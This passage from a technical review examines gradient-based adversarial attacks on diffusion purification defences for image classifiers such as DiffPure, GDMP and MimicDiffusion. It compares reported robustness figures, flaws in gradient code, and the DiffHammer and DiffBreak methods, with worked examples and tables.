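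Checkpointing is slower because every denoising step has to run twice. In the MEFA study's tests on an energy-based purifier, it took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation for the same number of steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing still worked at 1,500.

### DiffAttack's added loss, and a dispute about its gradients

DiffAttack combines two ideas. The first is an extra term in the loss. Kang and colleagues were concerned that a gradient passing back through thousands of layers would shrink to nothing or become extremely large, so they gave the attack something to aim at along the way:

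$$L=L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\right]$$

$L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$ while DiffPure adds noise, $x'_t$ is the image at the same level while it removes noise, and $d$ is the distance between them. The weights $w(t)$ and $\lambda$ balance the terms. Maximising the new term pushes the denoised images away from the noised ones at many noise levels.

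The second idea is to compute the gradient "segment-wise". Kang and colleagues describe storing the intermediate images, rebuilding the computation one segment at a time and applying the chain rule. They compare this to gradient checkpointing and say they were the first to use such a technique against diffusion purifiers.

In an appendix, the MEFA study calls DiffAttack an approximation that "does not represent the true gradient in a strict mathematical sense", although its main text cites DiffAttack as an example of exact backpropagation through checkpointing. Judging by the published equations, the appendix is wrong, because Kang and colleagues' recursion matches the one in the MEFA study apart from the numbering of the steps. The extra loss does not make the gradient approximate either, because it changes the function that the attacker maximises, and the new function also has an exact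 gradient.

The code is harder to judge. The MEFA study quotes two passages from DiffAttack's program. One handles purifiers that work in discrete steps, and it multiplies a stage's output $h(x)$ by the incoming gradient $g$, adds up the products and differentiates the sum:

$$\nabla_x\sum_i g_i\,h_i(x)=\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}g$$

With $g$ held fixed, this is the standard way to apply the chain rule exactly, so the passage does not support the claim that the gradients are approximate. The other passage, which handles DiffPure, differentiates the combined loss through the entire purifier in a single call, and the quoted lines do not include the code for the backward pass. According to the MEFA study, that code uses the adjoint method. If so, DiffAttack's gradients for DiffPure were approximate in practice, even though the published algorithm is exact.

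The concern about vanishing gradients seems exaggerated for DiffPure. Later attacks with checkpointing used only the classification loss and reduced the defence's accuracy to similar or lower levels.

### From 70.64% to 42.75%

The table follows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 is a larger classifier of the same family.

| Attack | Classifier | Images | Steps × draws | How the score was computed | Accuracy |
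|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint (2022) | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | AutoAttack's default × 20 | Lower result of two AutoAttack versions | 70.64% |
| PGD, surrogate (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | 200 × 20 | Mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| DiffAttack (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | Probably 64 or 128 | Several draws per step | During the attack | 46.88% |
| PGD, checkpointing, from *ADBM* (2024) | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | 200 × 20 | Mean of three runs | 45.83% |
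| AutoAttack's version of PGD, checkpointing, from MEFA (2026) | WideResNet-28-10 | 510 | 100 × 20 | Average output over 50 new draws | 42.75% |

The image count for DiffAttack is inferred from the six accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All six are whole multiples of 1/64, which would be very unlikely with a sample of 512. With 64 images, the standard error is about 6 points.

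The table shows one large drop after 2022 and broad agreement since then. The differences among the last four results may partly reflect chance, because even with 500 images, the choice of images produces a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The classifiers and scoring rules also differ, so the change from 46.84% to 42.75% does not show a steady improvement.

Li and colleagues also tested whether their attack had levelled off. Accuracy was 45.64% with 40 draws per step instead of 20, and 46.16% with 400 steps instead of 200. An earlier checkpointing attack by Chen and colleagues had left DiffPure with 53.52% accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few steps or draws. Exact gradients are therefore not enough to make an attack strong. The results on the tuned version of BaRT also showed that an attack can level off even when a better one exists.

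### How much of the drop came from the gradient

The 2022 and 2023 attacks differed in both optimiser and gradient, but Lee and Kim tested enough combinations to separate their effects. Every figure in this table is for WideResNet-28-10 with 512 images, and the top left one comes from Nie and colleagues.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 63.60% | 46.84% |

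Changing only the gradient lowered accuracy by 7 points, while changing only the optimiser raised it by almost 4. Changing both lowered it by nearly 24, so an evaluator who tried the improvements one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

Li and colleagues found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD even when both used exact gradients. Against a faster, five-step version of DiffPure, AutoAttack left accuracy at 62.70%, while PGD reduced it to 42.2%. They suggest that the defence's randomness interferes with the rule AutoAttack uses to adjust its step size.

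The MEFA study casts doubt on this explanation. It used AutoAttack's version of PGD, including the adjustable steps, and reached 42.75%, while PGD with a fixed step reached 41.76%. A more likely cause is that AutoAttack normally stops at the first error, the same weakness it had against BaRT. The MEFA attack instead saved the image with the highest loss, and in the study's example the loss was much lower at the first error than later.

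### Comparisons on the same images

Running several attacks on the same images removes differences between samples. The MEFA study did this with its 510 images and measured 50.59% with the surrogate process, about 8 points above its result with exact gradients.

The comparison is flawed because the two tests must have used different purifiers. Accuracy without any attack was 87.06% in the surrogate test and 93.33% in the other, and the way an attacker computes gradients cannot affect accuracy on unattacked images. The MEFA study attributes the lower figure to the surrogate's denoising steps, which suggests that the shortened purifier also replaced the real one in scoring. Some of the 8 points may come from this change. Li and colleagues list accuracies of 51.13% under the surrogate attack and 45.83% under their own, a gap of about 5 points, so exact gradients appear to help, but much less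 than the move away from the adjoint method did.

The re-test of the adjoint attack is less useful. The MEFA study reports 91.67% accuracy, far above the 70.64% and 74.38% that the other two teams found with the same method. It gives the sample as 100 images, but 91.67% is not a possible share of 100, though it does match 55 out of 60. Neither the small sample nor the scoring rule seems enough to explain the gap, so the re-test may be flawed.

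DiffAttack also looked weaker in the re-test. When the MEFA study scored DiffAttack's adversarial images with 50 new draws each, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the published 46.88%. With one new draw each, it was 55.49%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the difference, and the choice of images could account for more.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet tests used a budget of 4/255 and somewhat more noise. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, unlike the other two networks.

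| Classifier | Adjoint | DiffAttack | Checkpointing (MEFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | 22% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% | 34% |
| DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% | not tested |

Both newer attacks beat the adjoint method by about 10 points or more. It is unclear from the table which of the two is stronger, because the MEFA study used only 50 attack steps and 100 images, and a sample that small gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Its images were also easier than average: without an attack, DiffPure with ResNet-50 classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 67.79% in the original tests. That makes the drop to 22% under MEFA more striking, because accuracy started higher.

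### The cost of exact gradients

In the MEFA study, a single CIFAR-10 experiment on DiffPure took about nine days for only 510 images, on modest hardware (four workstations with three RTX A2000 cards each). In a separate comparison on identical hardware, exact gradients took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint method 23 minutes and the surrogate process 4 minutes. The adjoint method was slower than exact gradients and much weaker, so there is little reason to use it on this kind of purifier. The surrogate process is still sensible for a first test. Lee and Kim recommend it when exact gradients do not fit in memory, though checkpointing has made that problem less common.

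The settings of Li and colleagues require even more computation. With 200 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, the attack runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for each image, not counting the repeated runs that checkpointing requires. Such heavy computation explains the small samples and makes it hard for other teams to repeat a test.

### What the long chain adds to the defence

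Most of this computation comes from the number of denoising steps. Li and colleagues tested whether the steps make DiffPure more robust, using DDIM, a faster denoising method that adds no new noise along the way. Accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%. The extra steps therefore made the defence harder to test without making it more robust. The one-step version also needs only 4,000 runs of the diffusion network per attacked image, and it purifies and classifies an image in 0.06 seconds instead of 4.4.

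The noise that the original method adds during denoising also contributes less than it first appeared to. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure and 39.86% for a version that adds noise only at the start, which they took as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. With exact gradients, Li and colleagues found 45.83% for 100 steps with added noise and 41.21% without it. The difference was about 31 points in the first comparison and less than 5 in the second, though the two used different classifiers.

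In the five-step DDIM version, adding more noise at the start by raising $T$ from 100 to 150 increased accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02% but reduced accuracy without an attack from 92.38% to 87.89%.

DiffPure no longer outperforms adversarial training on the kind of attack it was first tested against. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Li and colleagues, four adversarially trained networks kept between 64% and 71% accuracy at a per-pixel budget of 8/255, while five-step DiffPure kept 42.2%. DiffPure did better when the attack used a limit the networks were not trained for. Under a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change, it kept 60.8% accuracy, while the networks kept between 28% and 32%.

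## Guided purification: errors in gradient code

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the attacker's program follows every calculation in the purifier. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier code for attacking diffusion purifiers and reported faults in every implementation that was meant to compute exact gradients. Some affect attacks on DiffPure, while others arise only with guided purifiers, which use the incoming image again during denoising.

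### How guidance works

DiffPure uses the incoming image once, when it adds the noise. With a lot of noise, the result can drift from the original picture. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a purifier, GDMP, that limits this drift by pulling the picture back towards the incoming image at every denoising step. The incoming image is still close to the clean one because the attacker's changes to it are small.

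Let $x$ be the incoming image and $x_t$ the partly cleaned picture at noise level $t$. GDMP makes a copy of $x$ with the same level of noise, $\tilde x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$, and moves $x_t$ towards it. If the squared difference measures the distance between the two, the step is

$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t)-c_t\,(x_t-\tilde x_t)+\sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\mu(x_t)$ is the result of ordinary denoising, $c_t$ sets the strength of the guidance and $z_t$ is new noise. In its main CIFAR-10 setting, GDMP adds 36 steps of noise, removes them and repeats the procedure four times.

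Wang and colleagues reported 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, but their attacker ignored the purifier and used only the classifier's gradient. Without guidance, accuracy under the same attack was 88.74%, so guidance added little. They also reported 79.57% accuracy under a BPDA attack with averaged draws.

*MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023) went further by starting purification from pure noise and using the incoming image only for guidance. Song and Lai reported 92.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.32% without an attack.

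### A gradient with one path missing

In GDMP, the incoming image affects the result along two paths: through the noisy picture at the start, and through the guidance at each step. A function with two terms shows what happens when a program leaves one path out:

$$y=a(x)+b(x),\qquad a(x)=x^2,\quad b(x)=-3x,\qquad y'=2x-3$$

A program that treats $b(x)$ as a constant still computes $y$ correctly, but it returns $2x$ as the derivative. At $x=1$ it gives $+2$ when the correct value is $-1$, so an attacker who wants to raise $y$ moves $x$ the wrong way. The faulty derivative looks plausible because it is finite, changes smoothly with $x$, and has the right sign when $x$ is below 0 or above 1.5. An attack with this fault can therefore work on some images and fail on others, as a correct attack would against a partly robust defence.

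The derivative of GDMP's step has the same structure, with $I$ as the identity matrix:

$$\frac{dx_{t-1}}{dx}=\left(\mu'(x_t)-c_t I\right)\frac{dx_t}{dx}+c_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,I$$

The first term is the influence of $x$ through the previous picture, and the second is its direct influence through the guidance. Basic checkpointing passes the gradient from each picture to the one before it, so it includes only the first term. In MimicDiffusion the starting picture is pure noise, so omitting the second term leaves a gradient of zero.

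If the guidance is itself a gradient, the attacker must differentiate through it as well as include the direct path. GDMP obtains the term $x_t-\tilde x_t$ by differentiating a distance. By default, PyTorch, which most of these attacks use, returns a gradient with no record of how it depends on the picture, so the backward pass treats the guidance as a constant. Both terms containing $c_t$ then disappear, and the attacker gets the gradient of an unguided purifier.

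The same fault can affect purifiers that clean an image by repeatedly adjusting it to lower a loss. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that attacks which fail to differentiate these adjustments properly can severely overstate robustness. Its purifier moves the image towards a target, which it holds fixed while computing each adjustment. Because the target depends on the image, the attacker's gradient must include that dependence.

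### The other faults

Kassis and colleagues also found a rounding problem. DiffPure denoises in continuous time, usually with a software library called torchsde. The library stores the time in one number format, but checkpointing code may use another in the backward pass. Each step subtracts a small amount from the time, and the two formats round the result differently, so the forward and backward passes run the denoising network at slightly different times. Kassis and colleagues think several earlier attacks probably had this fault, because torchsde is the standard library. GDMP counts its steps in whole numbers, so the fault should not affect it.

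Another error is to draw new noise when recomputing a step. This is harmless for plain DiffPure if the program has stored the pictures, because the noise is added at the end of each step and drops out of the derivative. The checkpointing procedure described earlier also stores the noise, which is necessary only when the noise changes the step's derivative. By the formula above, it does not in GDMP with squared-difference guidance, but it does with the structural similarity measure that GDMP uses on ImageNet, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast and is not quadratic.

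A much smaller discrepancy comes from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, which may use a different algorithm when a step runs a second time. In one test on DiffPure, this changed the gradient by less than one part in ten thousand. Forcing the library to use the same algorithm both times eliminated the difference.

The surrogate fault was specific to DiffHammer, an attack from 2024. Lee and Kim's surrogate process uses a shortened purifier for both the forward and backward passes. DiffHammer's code ran the purifier forwards in steps of 0.01, then went backwards through the stored images in steps of 0.02. The result was not the correct gradient for either the full purifier or the shortened one.

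Finally, earlier programs ran the draws for each attack step one after another, which made large numbers impractical, so most used 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel on one graphics card, where a gradient from 128 draws took about 53 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for a single draw. On a CIFAR-10 image, the spread between repeated estimates fell steeply as the number of draws rose to about 64.

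| Fault | Plain DiffPure | Guided purifiers | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few draws, run one at a time | Affected | Affected | Spread levels off at about 64 draws |
| Times differ between passes | Affected | Only with a continuous-time solver | 100% relative error at DiffPure's usual setting |
| Noise not reproduced | Unaffected | Affected if noise changes the slope | Not measured separately |
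| Guidance path omitted, or second derivatives off | Unaffected | Affected | Relative error above 10,000 times |
| Misapplied surrogate | Affected in DiffHammer | Affected in DiffHammer | About 100% relative error |

The relative error is the length of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients, divided by the length of the correct one. The 100% figure for rounding does not show that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the correct one, as Kassis and colleagues infer. A gradient that points in the correct direction but is twice as long as it should be also has a relative error of 100%, and PGD would take the same step with it because PGD uses only the signs. An error of 10,000 times means that the faulty gradient was far too long, but gives little information about its direction. The share of pixel values with the correct sign would have been more informative. The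 measurements also come from individual images, so the accuracy results are better evidence of how much the faults matter.

### DiffPure and GDMP after correction

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure and GDMP with corrected gradients, using 256 CIFAR-10 images, the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack with only ten steps but 128 draws per step, and scored each final image on a single new draw. DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test by Liu and colleagues that also used checkpointing. GDMP's accuracy was 19.53%, compared with 24.53% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack.

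The baselines come from other papers, which used different images, numbers of steps and numbers of draws, so the differences do not measure the effect of the corrections alone. For DiffPure, the corrected attack was no stronger than the two best attacks of 2023, Lee and Kim's surrogate and DiffAttack, which had both left accuracy at about 47%. The 14-point drop therefore mainly shows that Liu and colleagues' attack was weak.

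Extra draws probably do not explain all of that drop. In another comparison, Kassis and colleagues used only ten draws per step and adopted Liu and colleagues' stricter scoring rule, which counts an image as broken if any of 20 draws fails. Their results were still 25 points lower for DiffPure and 30 points lower for GDMP.

The 5-point gap on GDMP is harder to interpret. With 256 images, the standard error of the corrected result is about 2.5 points, and the baseline has its own margin of error. Lee and Kim's surrogate also shortened each of GDMP's four rounds from 36 denoising steps to six, which may have weakened the attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the guidance gradients, but the baseline may not have used guidance. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), Lee and Kim tested three guidance settings and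 found GDMP most robust without guidance. If the 24.53% comes from that version, the attack had no guidance gradients to omit.

Kassis and colleagues made a closer comparison on DiffPure with the larger WideResNet-70-16, running the same attack with surrogate and exact gradients and taking a majority vote over ten draws. Accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients, a difference of 11 images out of 256. This agrees with the earlier evidence that exact gradients lower accuracy by a few points more than a correctly implemented surrogate does.

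Much larger gaps can occur between two programs that are both described as computing exact gradients. The MEFA study attacked a discrete-step version of DiffPure and reduced its accuracy to 35.29%, while DiffAttack's code left it at 67.65% under the same scoring rule. DiffAttack also maximises an extra loss term, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from its gradient code.

### MimicDiffusion

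Kassis and colleagues then attacked MimicDiffusion with 128 draws per step and scored each image on 128 draws. With WideResNet-28-10, accuracy fell from the published 92.67% to 25.78% by majority vote. It was 2.73% when an image counted as correct only if all 128 draws were classified correctly. The larger classifier gave similar results of 27.73% and 4.3%.

The majority-vote figure puts a limit on how much of this fall the scoring could have caused. If the true label was not the most common one for an image, at most half of the draws gave that label. Even if every draw was correct for the other 25.78% of images, the average accuracy of a single draw was at most

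$$0.2578+0.7422\times0.5\approx63\%$$

At least 30 points of the fall from 92.67% must therefore come from a stronger attack. The 23-point gap between the two new scores comes from the choice of counting rule. The rule that requires 128 correct draws would lower accuracy even without an attack, because rare errors add up over repeated draws.

The stronger attack differed from the original in more than its guidance gradients, and Kassis and colleagues did not report the same attack with those gradients switched off. Their explanation is that the original test lacked second derivatives, so it had no meaningful gradient to follow. The published formulas raise a further problem. MimicDiffusion measures distance by adding up absolute differences, and the main guidance term is

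$$-R_t\left(\frac{\partial \hat x_t}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\mathrm{sgn}(\hat x_t-x)$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture and $R_t$ is a fixed strength. Song and Lai chose this distance because small changes to $x$ rarely alter the signs. If every value of $\hat x_t$ is further than ε from the clean image, the attacked and clean images give identical guidance.

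The sign function is flat on either side of its jump, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The second guidance term compares enlarged versions of the images in the same way. By these formulas, the exact gradient with respect to the incoming image is zero for almost every draw, and switching on second derivatives would not change that. Averaging would not help either, for the same reason it fails on a defence that outputs only 0 or 1.

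The corrected attack found a useful direction, so the program that Kassis and colleagues attacked may use a smoother guidance term than the formulas describe. One of Song and Lai's tests also suggests that the code and the formulas differ. With only the first guidance term, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 22.78%, which would be surprising if the gradient were zero. Adding the second term raised accuracy under attack to 89.10%, while accuracy without an attack rose only from 88.39% to 91.30%. A gain of 66 points from comparing enlarged copies of the same images was itself a reason to check the gradient.

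### Tests that catch a wrong gradient

Kassis and colleagues checked their code by comparing every picture recomputed in the backward pass with the one stored in the forward pass, and the two matched exactly. This test detects differences in time or noise, and the mismatch in DiffHammer. It cannot detect a missing gradient path, because a program that treats $b(x)$ as a constant still computes the right value of $y$.

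Comparing the gradient with one from ordinary backpropagation on a short purifier catches an omitted guidance path, provided that the ordinary version records that path. The MEFA study reports agreement to about one part in a million. However, the two gradients can agree and both be wrong if both programs call the same guidance code with second derivatives switched off. A very short chain can also hide errors that grow with length. In the DiffBreak measurements, the rounding error was negligible on short chains but exceeded 90% by 30 steps. Testing one image at a time frees memory for a longer chain.

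Finite differences avoid the problem of shared code because they use only the forward pass. The evaluator fixes all the random numbers $r$, picks a direction $v$ and checks that

$$\frac{L(x+hv,r)-L(x-hv,r)}{2h}\approx v\cdot\nabla_x L(x,r)$$

for a small $h$. In the two-path example at $x=1$, with $h=0.001$ and $v=1$, the left side is $-1$ and the faulty program returns $+2$. Checking each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values separately would take 6,144 runs of the purifier, but a random direction takes only two. Several random directions are enough to reveal most large errors. Another useful direction is the computed gradient itself, since the loss should rise along it at a rate equal to the gradient's length.

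The random numbers must be the same in both runs. If the loss typically varies by 0.1 between draws, using new noise for each run with $h=0.001$ would add an error of about 70 to the estimate. If $h$ is too large, curvature distorts the slope estimate, and if it is very small, rounding error can exceed the difference between the two losses. Evaluators can use high-precision arithmetic and check that the result is stable over several values of $h$.

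Agreement shows that the derivative is correct, but not that it is useful to an attacker. With MimicDiffusion's published formulas, a very small step would usually give zero for both derivatives, so the code would pass the check. Larger steps could cross the jumps and show that the loss does change.

Attacks still differ in how closely their gradients follow the full purifier. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a diffusion purifier, uses Lee and Kim's surrogate with 20 draws and calls it the most precise approximation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web-shop pages, differentiates through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. As a further check, the paper raised the perturbation budget to 128/255 on ten pages, and two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy. A change of that size can turn a page plain grey, so the attack was still missing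 adversarial examples unless the model could guess that many answers.

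## When different random draws need different perturbations

Correct code gives the attacker an exact gradient for each random draw, and averaging over enough draws gives an accurate estimate of the expected gradient. That average is useful only if one change to the image can fool the classifier on many draws at once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that diffusion purifiers often fail to meet this condition because different draws need different changes. Their gradients then conflict, and an attack that follows the average succeeds on few draws.

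Suppose the attacker controls a single number δ between −1 and 1. On 60% of draws the loss is $-(\delta-1)^2$, and the classifier errs when δ is above 0.5. On the other 40% the loss is $-(\delta+1)^2$, and the classifier errs when δ is below −0.5. The average loss is

$$-0.6(\delta-1)^2-0.4(\delta+1)^2=-(\delta-0.2)^2-0.96$$

The average loss peaks at δ = 0.2, which fools no draws. Maximising the loss on the larger group alone gives δ = 1, which fools 60% of draws even though its average loss is lower (−1.6 instead of −0.96). Extra draws only help the attacker find 0.2 more precisely.

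PGD with one draw per step does better on this example. Between −1 and 1, 60% of draws have a positive slope, and PGD uses only the sign, so with small steps it drifts to δ = 1 and fools the larger group. With five draws per step, the attacker averages the slopes before taking the sign, and the attack settles around 0.2. Averaging first helps when a few large gradients carry the useful signal, but here it gives the smaller group enough influence to keep the attack from reaching δ = 1.

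### DiffHammer's failure theorem

Wang and colleagues state a general condition for this kind of failure. The draws fall into two groups, A and B, with shares $p_A$ and $p_B$. Each group has a loss, $L_A$ or $L_B$, with a single peak, at $\delta_A$ or $\delta_B$. The losses must be strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\kappa_A$ or $\kappa_B$. The theorem says that EOT is less effective than an attack on one group if the peaks are far enough apart:

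$$\|\delta_A-\delta_B\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{8}{\kappa}\max\{p_AL_A(\delta_A),\ p_BL_B(\delta_B)\},\qquad \kappa=\min\{p_A\kappa_A,\ p_B\kappa_B\}$$

The proof uses the fact that no δ can be close to both peaks. Whichever δ the attacker chooses, at least one loss is far below its peak, so the average loss stays below what the better single-group attack achieves on its own group.

That comparison leaves out the single-group attack's effect on the other group, and it uses losses instead of errors. The theorem defines each loss by $L=\sigma^{-1}(P)$, where $P$ is the group's probability of error and σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. One example uses the logistic function for σ, two groups of equal size, and the losses $1-(\delta-1)^2$ and $1-(\delta+1)^2$, which just satisfy the condition. EOT gives δ = 0, where both losses are 0 and the attack fools half of all draws. Aiming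 at one group fools 73% of that group but only 5% of the other, or 39% overall. EOT is the better attack here, so the condition does not guarantee the failure that the theorem describes.

The 60/40 example still shows that the failure can happen. Whether it happens in practice is an empirical question, especially because the losses of real networks are not concave.

### How the attack selects draws

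DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of draws that one change can fool, and to follow only that group's gradients. It uses expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between guessing which group each item belongs to and improving the solution given those guesses. One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Purify the current image with ten new draws. For each draw $i$, record the loss $L_i$ and the gradient $g_i$ with respect to the purified image. This requires going back through the classifier only.
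2. Find one hypothetical change Δ to the purified images that would fool as many draws as possible, using the straight-line prediction $L_i+\Delta\cdot g_i$ for each new loss. No network has to run for this.
3. Give each draw the weight $q_i=\sigma(L_i+\Delta\cdot g_i)$, which is close to 1 if the change would probably fool it and close to 0 if not.
4. Add up the weighted gradients, and send the total back through the purifier along the path of a single representative draw.
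5. Blend the result with the gradient from the previous step, and pass it to an ordinary attack such as AutoAttack's version of PGD.

In the 60/40 example at δ = 0, both losses are −1 and the slopes are +2 and −2. The best hypothetical change is +1. The predicted losses are then 1 and −3, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.05, so the smaller group has almost no influence. At δ = 0.2, where the plain average gradient is zero, the weighted gradient is still about +0.6, so the attack continues towards the larger group.

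With only ten draws, the attacker can misjudge which group is larger. If the true split is 60/40, the smaller group supplies most of the ten draws about 17% of the time and ties with the larger group another 20%. A purifier also makes new draws at every step, so the attacker has to sort them again each time.

Step 4, which Wang and colleagues call gradient grafting, saves most of the computation. An exact calculation would take each $g_i$ back through its own run of the purifier $\phi_i$. Grafting uses one run, $\hat\phi$, for all of them:

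$$\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}g_i\ \approx\ \left(\frac{\partial\hat\phi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\sum_i q_i\,g_i$$

The attacker picks the run whose own gradient step should, by the same straight-line prediction, fool the most draws.

### What the original tests support

Wang and colleagues tested DiffHammer on 512 CIFAR-10 images with the WideResNet-70-16 classifier and a budget of 8/255. They scored each image by the share of ten draws that the classifier got right. DiffPure's accuracy was 52.73% under PGD with EOT and 42.54% under DiffHammer. For the guided purifier GDMP, the figures were 49.41% and 41.64%. DiffHammer needed only 10 to 30 steps to come close to its best result. The gap between the attacks was larger on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255, where DiffPure's accuracy was 54.30% under PGD and 38.36% under DiffHammer. The gap almost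 disappeared when the classifier behind the purifier was adversarially trained.

The part of this gain that came from selecting draws is harder to isolate, because DiffHammer also differs from the PGD baseline in its step rule, its blending of old and new gradients, and its grafting. The ablation study changes one component at a time but never switches selection off. The largest effect in that study came from ignoring the purifier's derivative, which raised DiffPure's accuracy by 27.44 points. Replacing grafting with a full gradient for every draw lowered accuracy by 3.52 points but took about ten times the computing time.

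The 27-point result allows a rough test of selection. Ignoring the purifier's derivative turns DiffHammer into BPDA with selected draws, and the same study also ran BPDA without selection, using the same step rule. On DiffPure, accuracy was about 70.0% with selection and 70.7% without. On GDMP it was 71.7% with selection and 80.6% without, so selection clearly strengthened the attack. On LM, a purifier that adjusts the image to make it more likely under a diffusion model, selection weakened the attack by about 2 points. Selection made almost no difference on DiffPure in this comparison, although poor gradients may hide some of its benefit.

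Two transfer attacks also came close to DiffHammer without selecting anything. One randomly transforms the image during the attack, and the other smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. They left DiffPure with 45.64% and 45.04%, so methods without selection can close most of the ten-point gap between PGD and DiffHammer.

Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence of conflict, but it has other explanations. On DiffPure, 46.3% of the attacked images fooled some of the ten draws but not others. That would also happen if every draw needed the same kind of change and some needed more of it than the budget allowed. They also report that gradients differ markedly between the draws that the algorithm selects and those it rejects. Since the algorithm sorts draws by their gradients, it would produce some difference even without natural groups.

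### DiffBreak's reply

DiffHammer's code had a fault in its purifier gradients, so Kassis and colleagues rebuilt the attack on their corrected code. They compared it with AutoAttack using exact gradients and no selection, on 256 images with ten draws per step. The table compares their results with the original ones and includes the strict rule, under which an image counts as correct only if all ten draws are correct.

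| Purifier | Scoring rule | PGD, original | DiffHammer, original | No selection, corrected | DiffHammer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Majority of ten | not tested | not tested | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| DiffPure | All ten correct | 31.05% | 22.66% | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| GDMP | Majority of ten | not tested | not tested | 16.80% | 25.39% |
| GDMP | All ten correct | 36.91% | 27.54% | 7.03% | 7.81% |

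The two original PGD figures come from the DiffHammer paper, because Kassis and colleagues print them the wrong way round.

Under majority vote, selection changed the result on DiffPure by three images, which is well within chance. On GDMP, the attack succeeded on 22 fewer images with selection. Kassis and colleagues conclude that selection has no advantage over a standard attack with correct gradients and can weaken the attack.

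Under the strict rule, however, DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the standard attack on DiffPure. Its lead of 7 points is nearly as large as the 8 points in the original tests. That difference of 18 images out of 256 is about as hard to attribute to chance as the difference of 22 images on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues treat the GDMP difference as real but dismiss differences under the strict rule as random variation. On GDMP, the original lead of 9 points disappeared once the gradients were correct.

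The GDMP result may also have a cause other than selection. Each of GDMP's four rounds uses new noise, so one draw's derivative may poorly approximate the others. If the rebuilt attack kept the grafting, that could explain some of the lost strength. Neither team ran the attack with and without selection while keeping everything else the same, so the value of selection on purifiers remains uncertain.

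### What DiffBreak's theorem rules out

Kassis and colleagues also reject DiffHammer on theoretical grounds. Their theorem is that a gradient attack on a diffusion purifier "optimizes the entire reverse diffusion process", which forces the purifier to produce images that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that this contradicts the idea that random draws divide into vulnerable and resistant groups, because the attacker can steer all of them.

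The proof starts from the probability of error for an incoming image $x$. If $u$ is a purified image and $p(u\mid x)$ is the chance that the purifier produces it, then

$$Q(x)=\int \Pr(\text{error}\mid u)\,p(u\mid x)\,du,\qquad \nabla Q(x)=\int \Pr(\text{error}\mid u)\,\nabla_x\,p(u\mid x)\,du$$

The classifier's response to a given $u$ is fixed, so an attacker can raise $Q$ only by changing which purified images are likely. The proof then shows that $\nabla Q$ equals the expected gradient over the purifier's random numbers, and that an average over many draws approaches it. (The published version integrates over the whole denoising path, which does not alter the argument.)

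Draws can still conflict when all of this is true. The theorem establishes that the input influences the purifier's output and that EOT estimates the right average gradient. The same holds for any suitably smooth random stage in front of a classifier, including one whose draws divide into two opposed groups. The attack changes only the denoising network's inputs and outputs, not its weights, although the theorem's wording suggests otherwise by giving the network "parameters" that depend on $x$.

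Their objection to fixed groups is stronger. The set of draws that the same change can fool may depend on how far the attack has already moved the image. DiffHammer partly accounts for this by recomputing the weights at every step.

The theorem is also about the average probability of error, while the 60/40 example averages a loss. Suppose each draw's probability of error rises steeply at its threshold. From δ = 0, the average probability then increases all the way to δ = 1, because the smaller group's probability of error is already low and can't fall much further. The attack fools 60% of draws without selecting any. From δ = −0.3, however, the attack moves left and fools only 40%. Averaging the probability removes the false peak at 0.2, but the starting point can still lead the attack to the smaller group. Kassis and colleagues say that their argument extends intuitively to other losses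 with the same aim, but the 60/40 example shows that it does not always do so.

### Randomised ensembles

A defence with only a few possible draws allows a much cleaner test. For example, a randomised ensemble picks one of several trained networks at random for each prediction. The attacker can compute the average over all the networks exactly, so a failed attack cannot be due to too few draws.

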